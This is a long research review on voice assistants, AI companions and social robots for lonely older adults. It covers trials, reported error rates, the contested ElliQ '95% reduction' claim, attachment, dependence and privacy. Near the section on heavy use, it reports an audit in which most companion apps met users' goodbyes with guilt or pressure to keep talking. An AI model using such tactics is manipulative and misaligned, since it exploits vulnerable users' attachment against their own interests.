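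LeadingAge's *AI Companions Are Having a Moment* reports that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. LeadingAge is an American association of organisations that serve older people, and one of its supporters, the New York care provider RiverSpring Living, took part in the study. LeadingAge gives no figures for the decrease and mentions no comparison group. Five of the 28 participants were missing at the end, so the average could also have improved because the people who felt worst dropped out.

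Suraj Samtani, a clinical psychologist at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and colleagues tried AI companions that people with dementia had helped design with twelve residents of a care home. Reported loneliness fell by 16% over five weeks. Samtani describes no control group and doesn't name the questionnaire or give the starting score, so the percentage can't be compared with other results.

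Samtani describes a resident with dementia, whom he calls Rose, who often returns to her traumatic childhood and the loss of her mother. Staff have about 30 minutes a day for each resident, but Rose talked to an AI companion called Viv for up to two hours at a time. Viv kept asking how she had coped, however often she repeated the story, which a command-based speaker could not have done. Hearing problems and language barriers kept some other residents from joining in, and several said they preferred to talk to people.

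### The Korean trial of AI care calls

ICT&health's *Als niemand belt, doet AI het... en redt levens* (2026) describes Talking Buddy, an AI service from the internet company Naver that phones tens of thousands of older people in South Korea. It asks about sleep, medicines and exercise in a conversation of a few minutes, and software alerts a social worker if an answer seems unusual.

In 2024 an AI calling service rang a 77-year-old woman, Chung Yun-hee, who had severe stomach pain and managed only a few words before hanging up. The software alerted a social worker, and Chung had an emergency operation. She said she rarely got to talk to her family and the calls made her feel somebody was paying attention. Other users play the piano for the AI or invite it to lunch, although they know it is a machine.

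A randomized trial led by Seoul National University should show whether calls like these reduce loneliness (ISRCTN registry, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, 2025, ISRCTN11098754). The older participants are aged 65 or over and already receive a public care service for people on lower incomes through four welfare centres. Living alone was not a requirement for taking part.

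For 12 weeks, one group received two AI calls a week on top of the usual service, which includes home visits and phone calls from care staff. The control group received only the usual service. Each AI call covered one to three questions on subjects such as meals, sleep and mood. Participants could talk about other things, but the researchers instructed the language model to steer them back towards health and well-being.

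The main outcome was loneliness at 12 weeks, measured with a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The researchers also measured mood with the WHO-5 and depression with the PHQ-9, and asked care workers about their workload and burnout.

The registry entry contains no results. The study was due to end in March 2026, and the researchers intend to publish by the end of March 2027.

The results, when they appear, will be fairly narrow in scope. Participants received at most 24 short calls, compared with 30 conversations of nearly 19 minutes in the Turkish study, so a disappointing result would not rule out a benefit from longer daily talk. The trial is registered as double-blind, but participants know whether a machine is calling them, and they rate their own loneliness. The researchers also registered the trial twelve days after enrolling the last participant, which makes it harder to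 check that they chose the main outcome in advance.

The trial's main strength is its size. It enrolled 400 people, though this total may include some of the care workers. If each group had 200 older people, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect of 0.28, the size of the effect found in Tokyo.

### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ is a talking robot about the size of a desk lamp, with a screen beside it. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics designed it for older people, and it starts conversations, suggests exercises, tells jokes and gives reminders. It does much of what newer assistants are meant to do, though it is not a smart speaker. Its makers report the most striking result in this field.

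The New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) began giving ElliQ to isolated older people in 2022. In August 2023, NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics issued a joint press release titled *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly*, an article in the local newspaper Altamont Enterprise, repeated the 95% figure and attributed it to a programme with 800 users.

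Both parts of that claim were wrong. The office's acting director, Greg Olsen, told Fortune that 95% of users had reported a reduction in loneliness (Fry, 2023, *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*). People who felt only slightly less lonely would count towards that figure as much as people who no longer felt lonely at all. The state had planned to place about 800 robots, but just over 300 people had received one by that September.

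Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, trace the 95% figure to 107 people who had had the robot for at least 30 days. About 102 of them, or 95%, said that they felt less lonely. The paper nevertheless repeats the phrase "95% reduction in loneliness".

A survey covered 173 ElliQ users from 15 programmes across the United States and Canada, some of whom were also among the 107. After at least 30 days, the robot itself asked them seven questions. Of those who answered, 80% agreed that its company made them less lonely, 74% reported a better quality of life since getting it (90% including "somewhat better"), and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

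These answers are hard to compare with a loneliness score, partly because nobody asked the same questions before the robot arrived. Feeling less lonely while a robot is talking is also different from being less lonely in general, as Pradhan and colleagues found with the Echo Dot. Some people may find it awkward to tell a friendly robot directly that it has not helped.

Only 173 of the 278 people the company approached replied to the survey, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not reply. If none of the others felt less lonely, the share who did would fall from 80% to 50%. The true share is probably between those figures.

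Lead author Elizabeth Broadbent said in an interview for Demaitre (2024), *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, that Intuition Robotics had mainly run the study of its own product, ElliQ. Her co-authors include Dor Skuler, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Demaitre also writes that the study had "randomized controls", but the published article describes no control group and calls for randomized trials, and Broadbent said a randomized trial was the next step.

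The 95% figure is not evidence about language models either. New York published it months before Intuition Robotics announced in January 2024 that it had added generative AI to the robot.

Individual accounts are a better reason to take ElliQ seriously. Fry interviewed Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow living alone, who loved the robot and wondered whether she could have got through the months after her husband's death without it. When she fell, it phoned her neighbour and then her daughter. Still, she didn't tell it anything very personal, because she did not quite trust a listening device. By then her husband had been dead for ten months, and grief tends to ease, so even she could not know how she would have felt without the robot.

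Researchers have run a randomized trial of ElliQ with people living alone. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a study at Baycrest, a centre for older people's care in Toronto, and a partner in San Francisco. Participants were 70 or over and had little daily contact with technology. Half received the robot for eight weeks while the others waited for theirs. The researchers measured loneliness, mood and quality of life.

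The registry lists the trial as completed, with 54 people instead of the planned 100, but the researchers do not seem to have published the results. With 27 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.76 standard deviations or larger. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against a benefit as modest as the one in Tokyo. The results would still be more informative than the 95% figure because the trial had a comparison group.

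In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch began looking for people aged 65 and over to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. Its announcement, Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), still cites the company's 95% figure as demonstrating that the robot is effective. But the study's leader, Melissa Morrow, wants to learn what people find useful and says that if the robot does not fit into somebody's life, "that is a finding too".

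### What older people hope for and fear

Satake and colleagues (2026) asked older people in Britain and Japan what would make a companion robot acceptable in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*. In London, 17 people living in the community tried a robot in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment had one at home for a week and were then interviewed. The researchers did not set out to test whether the robot reduced loneliness, and a week would have been too short to do so.

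Participants in both countries thought a companion robot could support lonely older people. Some felt it had a social presence, but they also found that its conversation lacked depth or did not always suit them. They worried about what would happen to their data, who would have access to such a robot, and whether it would replace human contact.

Much of what participants said was about how long the robot took to answer, whether it let them finish, and how easily they could control it at home. A delay that would go unnoticed after a request for the weather can spoil a conversation, and the assistant may start replying while a person is still searching for a word.

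## Learning, misunderstandings and giving up

Many older adults who own a voice assistant use it little or stop altogether. Before it can become a daily habit, someone has to connect the device to the internet, and the owner has to remember the wake word, phrase requests in a way the software can recognize, hear the reply and find it useful.

People who live with someone can get help at each step. Before language models arrived, Zubatiy and colleagues studied pairs in which one person had mild cognitive impairment. The other person often stopped trying to teach the commands and took over the task instead. People who live alone have nobody to take over the task for them.

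### Setting up

A smart speaker needs Wi-Fi and an account, and the owner usually has to set up both through a phone app. Green (2026) reports in *What makes AI useful for older adults?* that AARP found technology meant to help older people live at home can fall short because of complicated set-up, unclear instructions and products that do not suit their homes.

Studies rarely record failures during setup, because the researchers usually set up the devices themselves. In the month-long study reported in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024), a researcher placed an Echo Dot where each participant wanted it, installed the Alexa app and taught the software to pronounce the participant's name. The researcher also gave a lesson and left printed instructions, including a page on internet problems, and participants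 could phone for help at any time.

Other studies select people who will find set-up easier. A University of Nebraska trial of Alexa routines accepted only people who already had wireless internet at home, which would have ruled out many of the Georgia residents in McCloud and colleagues' study. People would probably use the speakers less than in these studies if a welfare office simply mailed them out.

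### A month of failed requests

Mahmood and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens next. Their participants were aged 66 to 94 and lived in 15 homes, 11 with one occupant and four with a couple. Amazon's logs leave out many failures, so the researchers built a small recorder that stood beside the Echo Dot. It recorded from when the speaker's blue light came on until ten seconds after the light went out, so it often caught what the person said or tried next.

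Over four weeks, 632 of 2,552 exchanges failed, almost one in four. The true figure may be higher, because the recorder would have missed many of the times when someone called the device and it didn't light up.

| Where the exchange failed | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person used the wrong wake word or did not finish the request | 72 | 11% |
| The device missed, cut off or misheard the words, or woke by accident | 154 | 24% |
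| The device captured the words correctly but gave a wrong reply or none | 406 | 64% |

When people used the wrong wake word, they nearly always said "Alexis". The light came on, but the software classified the speech as not meant for the device and gave no hint of what had gone wrong. The device cut people off only about 30 times, but the researchers had switched on a setting that allows more time to finish a sentence. Cut-offs may be more common in homes without it.

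In the largest group of failures, the software recognized the user's words correctly but responded incorrectly. In 130 cases, it gave a stock apology, such as "Sorry, I don't know about that". Users can't tell from this whether the task is impossible or only needs different wording, so they don't know whether it is worth trying again.

Reminders should be among the most useful functions for someone living alone, but 88 of 251 exchanges about them failed. (A table of success rates in the same article implies 129 failures.) In 69 of the 88, the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing, often by saying something natural like "thank you" or "I got it". One 73-year-old woman who lived alone told the ringing device twice that she had taken her medicine, and it apologized each time. When she tried to cancel the medicine, it asked for the date of the event she wanted to delete,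 and the ringing stopped only with the command "Cancel the alert".

Simple requests worked much more often than questions seeking information, which failed 43% of the time. Questions about health failed more than half the time. Timers worked 90% of the time, calls and messages worked 99% of the time, and requests for the time always worked.

The one-in-four figure counts every repeated attempt as a new exchange, so it overstates how often people failed to get what they wanted. Of the 2,552 exchanges, 446 were retries, which leaves about 2,100 new requests. Of these, 346 (16%) had problems and 186 (9%) never succeeded, which is about three a week per home. Such a failure matters much more when someone is checking whether she has already taken a tablet than when she is asking for a joke.

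Participants did not get better at avoiding errors, and the failure rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks. They mostly responded to a failure by repeating themselves. The device tried to clear up the problem itself after fewer than 5% of errors, for example by asking for the rest of an incomplete request. These attempts succeeded more often than the participants' own. People seem to learn little from practice alone when the device doesn't tell them what went wrong.

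Even so, most of them liked having the speaker. At the end, each household could keep it or take $50, its market price, and 12 of the 15 kept it.

### How much has better technology solved?

Researchers measure speech recognition accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives rates of 20% to 30% for the best systems in 2005. The best system now has a rate of about 2% when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they talk freely.

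Those figures are for speech in general, but older speakers seem to be benefiting from the progress too. Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, 2025) tested recognition software on recordings of older Dutch adults. General multilingual models did better than models tuned for older Dutch speakers, though some recordings still produced many errors.

Speech recognition still makes many more mistakes with people who have dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Alexa. The word error rate was about 12% for people without cognitive impairment, 14% for those with mild impairment and 32% for those with dementia. At 32%, a six-word command such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on" contains about two errors. Quiet speech and an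 unsteady voice made errors more likely. Two further people with dementia had so much trouble saying the wake word that the researchers left them out.

Cohn and colleagues ran the recordings through two versions of Whisper, a freely available speech recognition model, both small enough to run on a laptop. Amazon's software may do better, and the larger Whisper version made fewer errors than the smaller one, especially for people with dementia. But participants read from a script. In ordinary life they would also have to find the words, and Cohn and colleagues expect the gap to be wider there.

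Accent matters too. Cohn and colleagues cite research in which software made more errors with speakers of African American English and people who had learned English as a second language. Their own sample included only seven Black participants, too few to test this well.

Perfect speech recognition would have prevented at most a quarter of the failures that Mahmood and colleagues recorded. Language models could help with the larger group, in which the assistant got the words right but responded wrongly. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026), a care robot carried out 84 of 90 spoken requests with a language model and 44 when it relied on keywords. Both versions handled plain commands well, but the keyword version failed on every indirect request, such as "I'm thirsty". A woman who tells a ringing speaker that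 she has taken her medicine is also making an indirect request, for it to stop ringing.

In the third week, Mahmood and colleagues added ChatGPT, a language model, to the Echo Dots as an optional skill and phoned everyone to explain it. About 69% of exchanges with it succeeded, compared with 57% of ordinary questions to Alexa. But people in only four of the 15 homes used it, mainly around the day it was added. One man found opening a skill "too cumbersome" and disliked the idea of an artificial conversation. Those who used it had trouble ending a conversation because the program did not recognize "nothing else, thank you" as a request to stop. The woman with the medicine reminder thought she hadn't been "thinking fast enough" for it.

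Alexa+ has a built-in language model, so users don't have to open a skill to reach one. This may also raise their expectations. Zubatiy and colleagues describe a former English teacher who discussed a book with their language-model program, Robin, and compared Robin to a student who had read only the study guide.

### From the first month to the first year

In *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*, Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues (2026) report on the first month of a six-month study. They gave 20 older people living in their own homes a Google Nest Hub, a smart speaker with a screen, and taught them to use it. Beforehand, all 20 expected it to be easy.

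Over a month, participants made an average of 6.3 requests a day, about the same as the households in the error study. The standard deviation was 10.8, so a few heavy users account for much of that average. The abstract also gives the highest total for the month as 277, which can't be right because the standard deviation of the totals was 324. People mostly asked for music and other entertainment, reminders, timers and the weather. They complained that the device misrecognized words and did not always read search results aloud. Some were out too much to use it as they had planned. Participants coped by sticking to the features they liked and learning one at a time.

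After a year, few owners may still use the device much. For *Alexa is a Toy*, Trajkova and Martin-Hammond (2020) held focus groups with 38 people aged 65 and over in an American retirement community, 36 of whom had owned an Echo for at least a year. Seven of the 36 used it daily, 24 used it only a little and five had stopped. All had volunteered for a programme to try the device, so people who got one without asking might well use it less.

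Their main reason was that the Echo did nothing essential for them, and technical trouble mattered less. One man preferred to check the weather on his phone because it showed the days ahead. Others could look things up faster on an iPad. They often used the Echo for music but still described themselves as non-users, because they could easily have managed without it.

Most of these participants were well off, highly educated and used to computers. The speaker may be more useful to people who aren't. *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults* (Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which older people who seldom used computers preferred a speaker for finding information because it was quicker and needed no typing or passwords.

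Some owners also felt that asking a machine to do something they could still do themselves would make them less independent. They could imagine wanting that help later, if their sight or movement got worse. One man who could no longer see a clock already used his speaker every day to ask the time, hear about community events and remind himself of appointments. This suggests that the best time to offer a speaker may be after someone has lost an ability, though learning something new may be hardest then.

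Spouses were the other common obstacle. One woman switched her Echo on only when her husband was out, because he worried about privacy, and one man hardly used his because the voice frightened his wife. Another man had hearing loss and kept turning the volume up, which bothered his wife, whose hearing was sharp. People who live alone don't have these conflicts, so they may use a speaker more than the participants as a whole. About 42% of the participants lived alone, but Trajkova and Martin-Hammond do not report their use separately.

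Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed ten people in an assisted living community, all of whom were still using Alexa daily after at least a year. They had learned from live demonstrations and a weekly one-page flyer with commands to try. One resident kept the flyer on the wall above the device. Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's participants, by contrast, got suggestions by email from Amazon, and one participant called 99% of the suggestions silly.

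The study included only residents who had kept using the device, so there is no way to tell how many others had given up or whether the flyers helped. Pandemic restrictions may also have encouraged use, since the interviews took place in late 2020, when residents were kept in their rooms with little else to do. Even among these satisfied users, three wanted reminders for things like appointments but did not know how to set them.

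### Personalized routines

Fitting a speaker to people's tastes might keep them using it. In the best test of this, the Nebraska trial by Shade and colleagues, the personalized group started 75% of their 168 prescribed routines and the standard group 60%, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

The whole difference between the groups came from the mornings, when the personalized group started 88% of their routines and the standard group 58%. In the evenings, both started about 62%. The 88% is based on a corrected figure. The article gives the personalized group's average as 62.24 morning routines out of 84, but that must be a misprint, because the group's total of 126.53 minus its 52.29 evening routines leaves 74.24, and only 74.24 fits the average for all 50 participants.

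Participants in the personalized group also found their routines easier to use, scoring them 74.5 out of 100 compared with 66.3. The personalized routines greeted people by name, offered a meditation for their type of pain, played their favourite artists and let them choose between jokes, devotional readings and stretching. Because the trial tested these features together, it can't show which of them mattered.

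Participants one standard deviation more extraverted than average started about two dozen more routines over the 12 weeks (0.42 standard deviations). The evidence is thin, because the five personality traits together explained only 14% of the variation in use, which was not statistically significant. Shade and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which lonelier people tended to be less extraverted, so if the link is real, the people who most need help with loneliness might use the routines least.

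The percentages may also be lower among everyone who joined the trial. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Loneliness Epidemic Tailoring Interventions to Reduce Loneliness and Pain* (NCT05387447), lists 58 participants, eight more than the article analyses. If those eight dropped out without starting any routines, the overall rate would fall from 68% to 59%.

According to the registry, the researchers planned to test whether the routines reduced loneliness and to measure outcomes before and after the 12 weeks. The trial is complete, but the 2025 article reports only use, usability and personality, not loneliness or pain. The 2023 report on 37 participants did include pain, which fell no more in the personalized group than in the other group. Loneliness scores could show which version of the routine works better, but not whether either is better than no device, because everyone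 in the trial had an Echo Dot.

### Choices that might keep people using it

**Training and follow-up.** None of these studies compared people who had training with people who had none, so the evidence for training is indirect. One lesson and a printed guide did not reduce errors in the study by Mahmood and colleagues. Later contact may help more. Participants in that study briefly used the speaker more after the researchers reminded them of it, and most of McCloud and colleagues' participants, whom staff phoned every week, were still using theirs several times a week after three months. The experience of Grigorovich and colleagues' participants suggests that a trainer should introduce one feature at a time, beginning with one the person already wants.

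**Conversational style.** In *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023) tested whether older people prefer a formal or a friendly assistant. They brought 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 into a mock home, where a smart speaker guided them through games on a tablet. A researcher in another room secretly controlled the speaker from a script. Half the participants heard a formal version that called itself "RAVA" in the third person and said it was "pleased to make your acquaintance", while the others heard a friendly version that used "I" and said it was excited to meet them.

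The older group was more willing to keep using the friendly version than the formal one, while the middle-aged group had no preference. Older people tended to compare the formal assistant to a librarian or teacher and the friendly one to a relative or friend. The assistant's style made no detectable difference to how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they found it.

This was one session with about a dozen older people per version, and people who say they would keep using a device may not do so. The friendly script also wasn't very informal. A separate panel of 145 people rated it 4 on a scale from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), and rated the other script 5.3. A friendly manner may also lead people to expect conversations that a command-based assistant can't hold.

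A device that speaks first helps people who forget it is there, as some of Mahmood and colleagues' participants did. Scheduled messages were also central to the Brazilian trial in which participants' distress and blood sugar improved. But messages can come too often. In the community that Upadhyay and colleagues studied, Alexa announced the day's activities as often as every 15 minutes, and two of the ten residents went back to a printed schedule.

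Robin speaks only at times the resident has chosen. This fits *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers which found that older people wanted full control over such systems. A device that speaks first should also be easy to silence, and most of the reminder failures in the error study came from people trying to silence the device. It is hard to tell whether Robin's messages work, because a resident who doesn't answer may have heard all she needed, or may have been in the bathroom and missed the message.

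**A button and a screen.** Cohn and colleagues suggest a button for people who can't manage the wake word. They did not test one, but it would also avoid the "Alexis" problem. The evidence on screens is mixed. In Jones and colleagues' study, loneliness fell more with an Echo Show than with an Echo Dot, but in Landucci and colleagues' trial, people with chronic pain used a smart display less than a laptop. A screen can show the week's weather at a glance, which some of the Echo owners missed having. But it can make the voice less useful to people with poor sight if the device displays search results without reading them out.

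## Dependence, lost human contact and privacy

The possible harms of voice assistants fall mainly on people who keep talking to one every day. They may come to rely on it for practical tasks and be stuck when it fails, or grow fond of it and suffer when they lose it. A few may use it compulsively, continuing even though they no longer enjoy it or are losing sleep or friends because of it. The device may also reduce human contact, either because its owner stops looking for company or because relatives and care services decide that they can do less. It also sends what its owner says to a company's servers, where others may get access to it.

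Dependence and lost human contact can occur separately. Jean, one of the five residents in England whom Astell and Clayton interviewed, said she could not think how she had existed without her speaker, explaining that she always had music on. She had said much the same about her iPad, which had "all my friends on it". She relied heavily on both devices, but the iPad kept her in touch with people.

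### Relying on a useful device

A woman who has long used a paper list to keep track of her tablets may stop using it once a speaker reminds her to take them. If her internet connection then fails, she has neither the list nor the reminder. Some of the Echo owners in Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's focus groups worried more generally that asking a machine to do things for them would make them less independent. None of the studies in this report tested whether people lose a skill or habit once they rely on a speaker for it.

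The Brazilian IVAM-ED trial is somewhat reassuring because its speakers reminded people about insulin, and insulin mistakes can be dangerous. Matzenbacher and colleagues found no severe episodes of low blood sugar in either group over the 12 weeks, and no adverse events that participants linked to the device. One person complained about how often the device spoke. Three participants died, of a stroke, an infection and heart failure, and the researchers did not attribute these deaths to the trial.

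But the speaker group had only 56 people, so even if none of them came to harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also covered only the weeks when the reminders were running, so it could not measure the danger of relying on them, which comes when they stop.

### Attachment

After the trial, da Costa, Matzenbacher and colleagues published interviews with people from the speaker group in *"She has become my best friend"* (*Acta Diabetologica*, 2025). Nearly 30% of the participants spoke of the device in human terms. The researchers suggest that seeing the speaker as almost human may have helped reduce distress and improve quality of life.

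Attachment can explain only part of the result. The speaker group finished 1.28 points below the control group in mental distress. If only the 30% who humanized the device had benefited, they would have had to improve by about 4.3 points on average (1.28 divided by 0.3), more than half the group's average starting score of 7.9. More likely, some people who thought of the speaker as a gadget felt better too. People who were already feeling better may also have spoken more warmly about it.

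People can become attached to a voice assistant while knowing that it is a machine. In *Virtual Home Assistant Use and Perceptions of Usefulness by Older Adults*, one participant said good night to the speaker every evening and felt "a kinship with Alexa", then laughed and added that of course it was a machine. *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers* describes older owners who thought that other devices could do the same tasks just as well. One of them, a woman of 69, stressed her emotional bond with the speaker instead. For these owners, the bond made occasional errors acceptable, and it may be why they kept using a device that many of Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's participants had stopped using.

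Experiments with language models suggest that a bond like this can grow without doing the person much good. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) produced five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

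At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. People who talked to the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less and less understood. Four weeks of daily conversation brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

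Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern researchers also see in addiction. But six points out of 100 is a small difference, and a little sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations doesn't amount to dependence. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, and probably few were as isolated as the homebound people in Kansas.

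The results matter more for newer assistants than for command-based ones. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than either the cold or the warmest ones. A command-based Echo that reads out a forecast is probably near the cold end, while Alexa+, with its more sympathetic voice, is probably closer to the middle.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of chatbot users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more signs of problematic use. If a voice assistant had the same effect on an older person living alone, a trial that measured only loneliness could count the result as a success and miss the dependence.

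### Heavy use

The most widely reported evidence that heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness comes from an experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day.

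Neither the form nor the subject made a significant difference to loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were also more dependent.

In the newer abstract of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of voice, a disappointing result for anyone who hopes that speech makes an assistant better company. In an earlier version, voice chatbots seemed to ease loneliness and dependence more than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Some press coverage still relies on the earlier version.

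Although the study was randomized, participants chose how much to talk to the chatbot, so the link with heavy use is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Something else, such as a bad month, could also have caused both. The participants were adults in general, so the findings apply only indirectly to older adults who use voice assistants at home.

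Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with older people. A study of a different group points the same way but has a similar weakness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower well-being at the time, but intensive use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later (standardized coefficient -0.03, p = 0.51). If heavy use gradually lowered well-being, one would expect a stronger link between the two surveys.

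*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI companions, found that some of the heaviest users described a cycle of confiding a problem, receiving sympathy and coming back with the next one. One participant was sad to be "venting to an AI" because it felt as if there was nobody else. Some companion apps also make it hard to end a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or language about physically holding them back. These tactics kept people talking longer.

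But the same review describes a 21-day trial, apparently the Princeton one, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Older people don't appear to use ordinary smart speakers compulsively. In Yan and colleagues' study, Nebraska residents spent less than two minutes a day interacting with theirs, and the most common problem in studies of long-term owners was that people stopped using them. A device that can hold a conversation may be different. Rose, the care home resident with dementia, talked to her AI companion for up to two hours at a time. Whether that was too much depends on what she would otherwise have been doing.

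### Less time with people

Critics of giving speakers to lonely people worry that the devices make it easier for others to stay away. A son who knows that his mother's speaker will remind her to take her tablets and call for help if she falls may phone her less often. A council that has bought speakers may cut back on home visits. Larubbio, Grba and Freed (2025), in *Navigating Privacy and Trust*, cite an analysis of an online forum where people caring for older relatives sought support for their guilt about their relatives' loneliness. That guilt may prompt visits, so a device that relieves it could reduce them.

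Families can see the same arrangement differently. *Virtual Home Assistant Use and Perceptions of Usefulness by Older Adults* describes a participant who had fallen two or three times and got a device because their daughter worried about another fall while she was out. The participant felt more secure, and the daughter presumably worried less.

In SK Telecom's survey of NUGU users living alone, more than three-quarters had contact with their families that the device could displace. The usual reply to critics, that many recipients have no visitors to lose, is therefore true of only some of these users.

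It also matters when people use the device. Before he had a speaker, Jack, the loneliest of Astell and Clayton's participants, saw his family once a week, rode his scooter into town and played Scrabble with other residents in the afternoons. He found the evenings difficult. He came to use the speaker for the morning news, for help with his crossword in the early evening and for classical music until bedtime. On this account, it replaced silence and television but not the Scrabble games.

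Few researchers have counted older people's social contacts before and after a device arrived. In the Tokyo trial, people with a robot saw or spoke to others as often as people without one, but four weeks is probably too short for a family to change its habits. The closest example of a service withdrawing human contact comes from Houston, where participants' depression scores rose after an Echo Show took over the questions that staff had asked by phone, though Nunez and colleagues did not design the study to test the effect of that change.

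In the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (-0.17), and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They conclude that the results are consistent with chatbots displacing time with other people. However, they measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so people with less company may have been more likely to turn to chatbots. The effect is also tiny, since a person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route.

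If a machine replaced even slight human contact, that could be a real loss. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested this on 296 first-term university students, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For two weeks, the students exchanged messages with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer, or wrote a short journal entry. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that those with a human partner became less lonely and those with the chatbot did not, although both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. Li told the news site 404 Media that chatbots might take away people's incentive to seek out human connection.

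New students are surrounded by possible friends, so a stranger's messages may be more promising for them than for a housebound woman of 85. The evidence is also mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided bonds, cites two studies in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

### When the device or service goes away

All five of Astell and Clayton's participants wanted to keep their speakers at the end of the eight weeks. Jack said he would be lost without his, and Angela bought one of her own.

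Participants in other studies had to give the device back. In the Tokyo trial, staff collected the robots after four weeks from people who had joined because they were lonely. They handed out the last questionnaire at the same visit, so the trial could not show whether anyone missed the evening messages a month later. An Echo Dot costs about $50, so it is easy to let participants keep one, as Mahmood and colleagues did. But the Tokyo robots depended on operators working in shifts and would have stopped answering without them.

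Most people may not mind much when regular calls from a program end. Few of Noufi and Ravi's participants rang the program themselves after the weekly calls ended. But the loneliest people are likely to mind most, and an average can hide this.

The documented cases of distress come from users of companion apps. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research on Replika, an AI friend or partner app, whose users reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended some of its functions. *CoMPASS* cites an analysis of an online community for people with AI partners, whose members grieved when a company replaced one model version with another. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports interviews with people who had strong bonds to an AI, nearly all of whom were distressed at the thought of losing it or its shared memories. A software update can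 end one of these relationships overnight, whereas someone who loses a human friend can usually ask about the reason or argue with it.

These accounts do not concern older people with smart speakers, whose attachments are mostly milder, but their assistants are changing too. Google is replacing its Assistant with Gemini, so an owner who has said good night to the same voice for six years may find that it answers differently. Some American states subsidize companion robots through public health programmes, as Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, and a budget cut could end such a subsidy even if people had become attached to their robots.

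### Who can hear or read what is said

Several other parties may have access to what a person living alone says to a smart speaker, though the person may feel that the remark stays in the room.

| Who | What they may hear or read |
|---|---|
| The company | The recording, the transcript and the reply, until someone deletes them |
| Makers of add-on functions | The content of a request that the company sends them |
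| Whoever holds the account | The whole history, including the recordings |
| Care staff in some programmes | Answers about sleep, mood, meals and pain |
| Researchers | The log of requests, for as long as the study has access to it |
| Anyone in the room | Whatever the device says aloud, such as a reminder about medicine |

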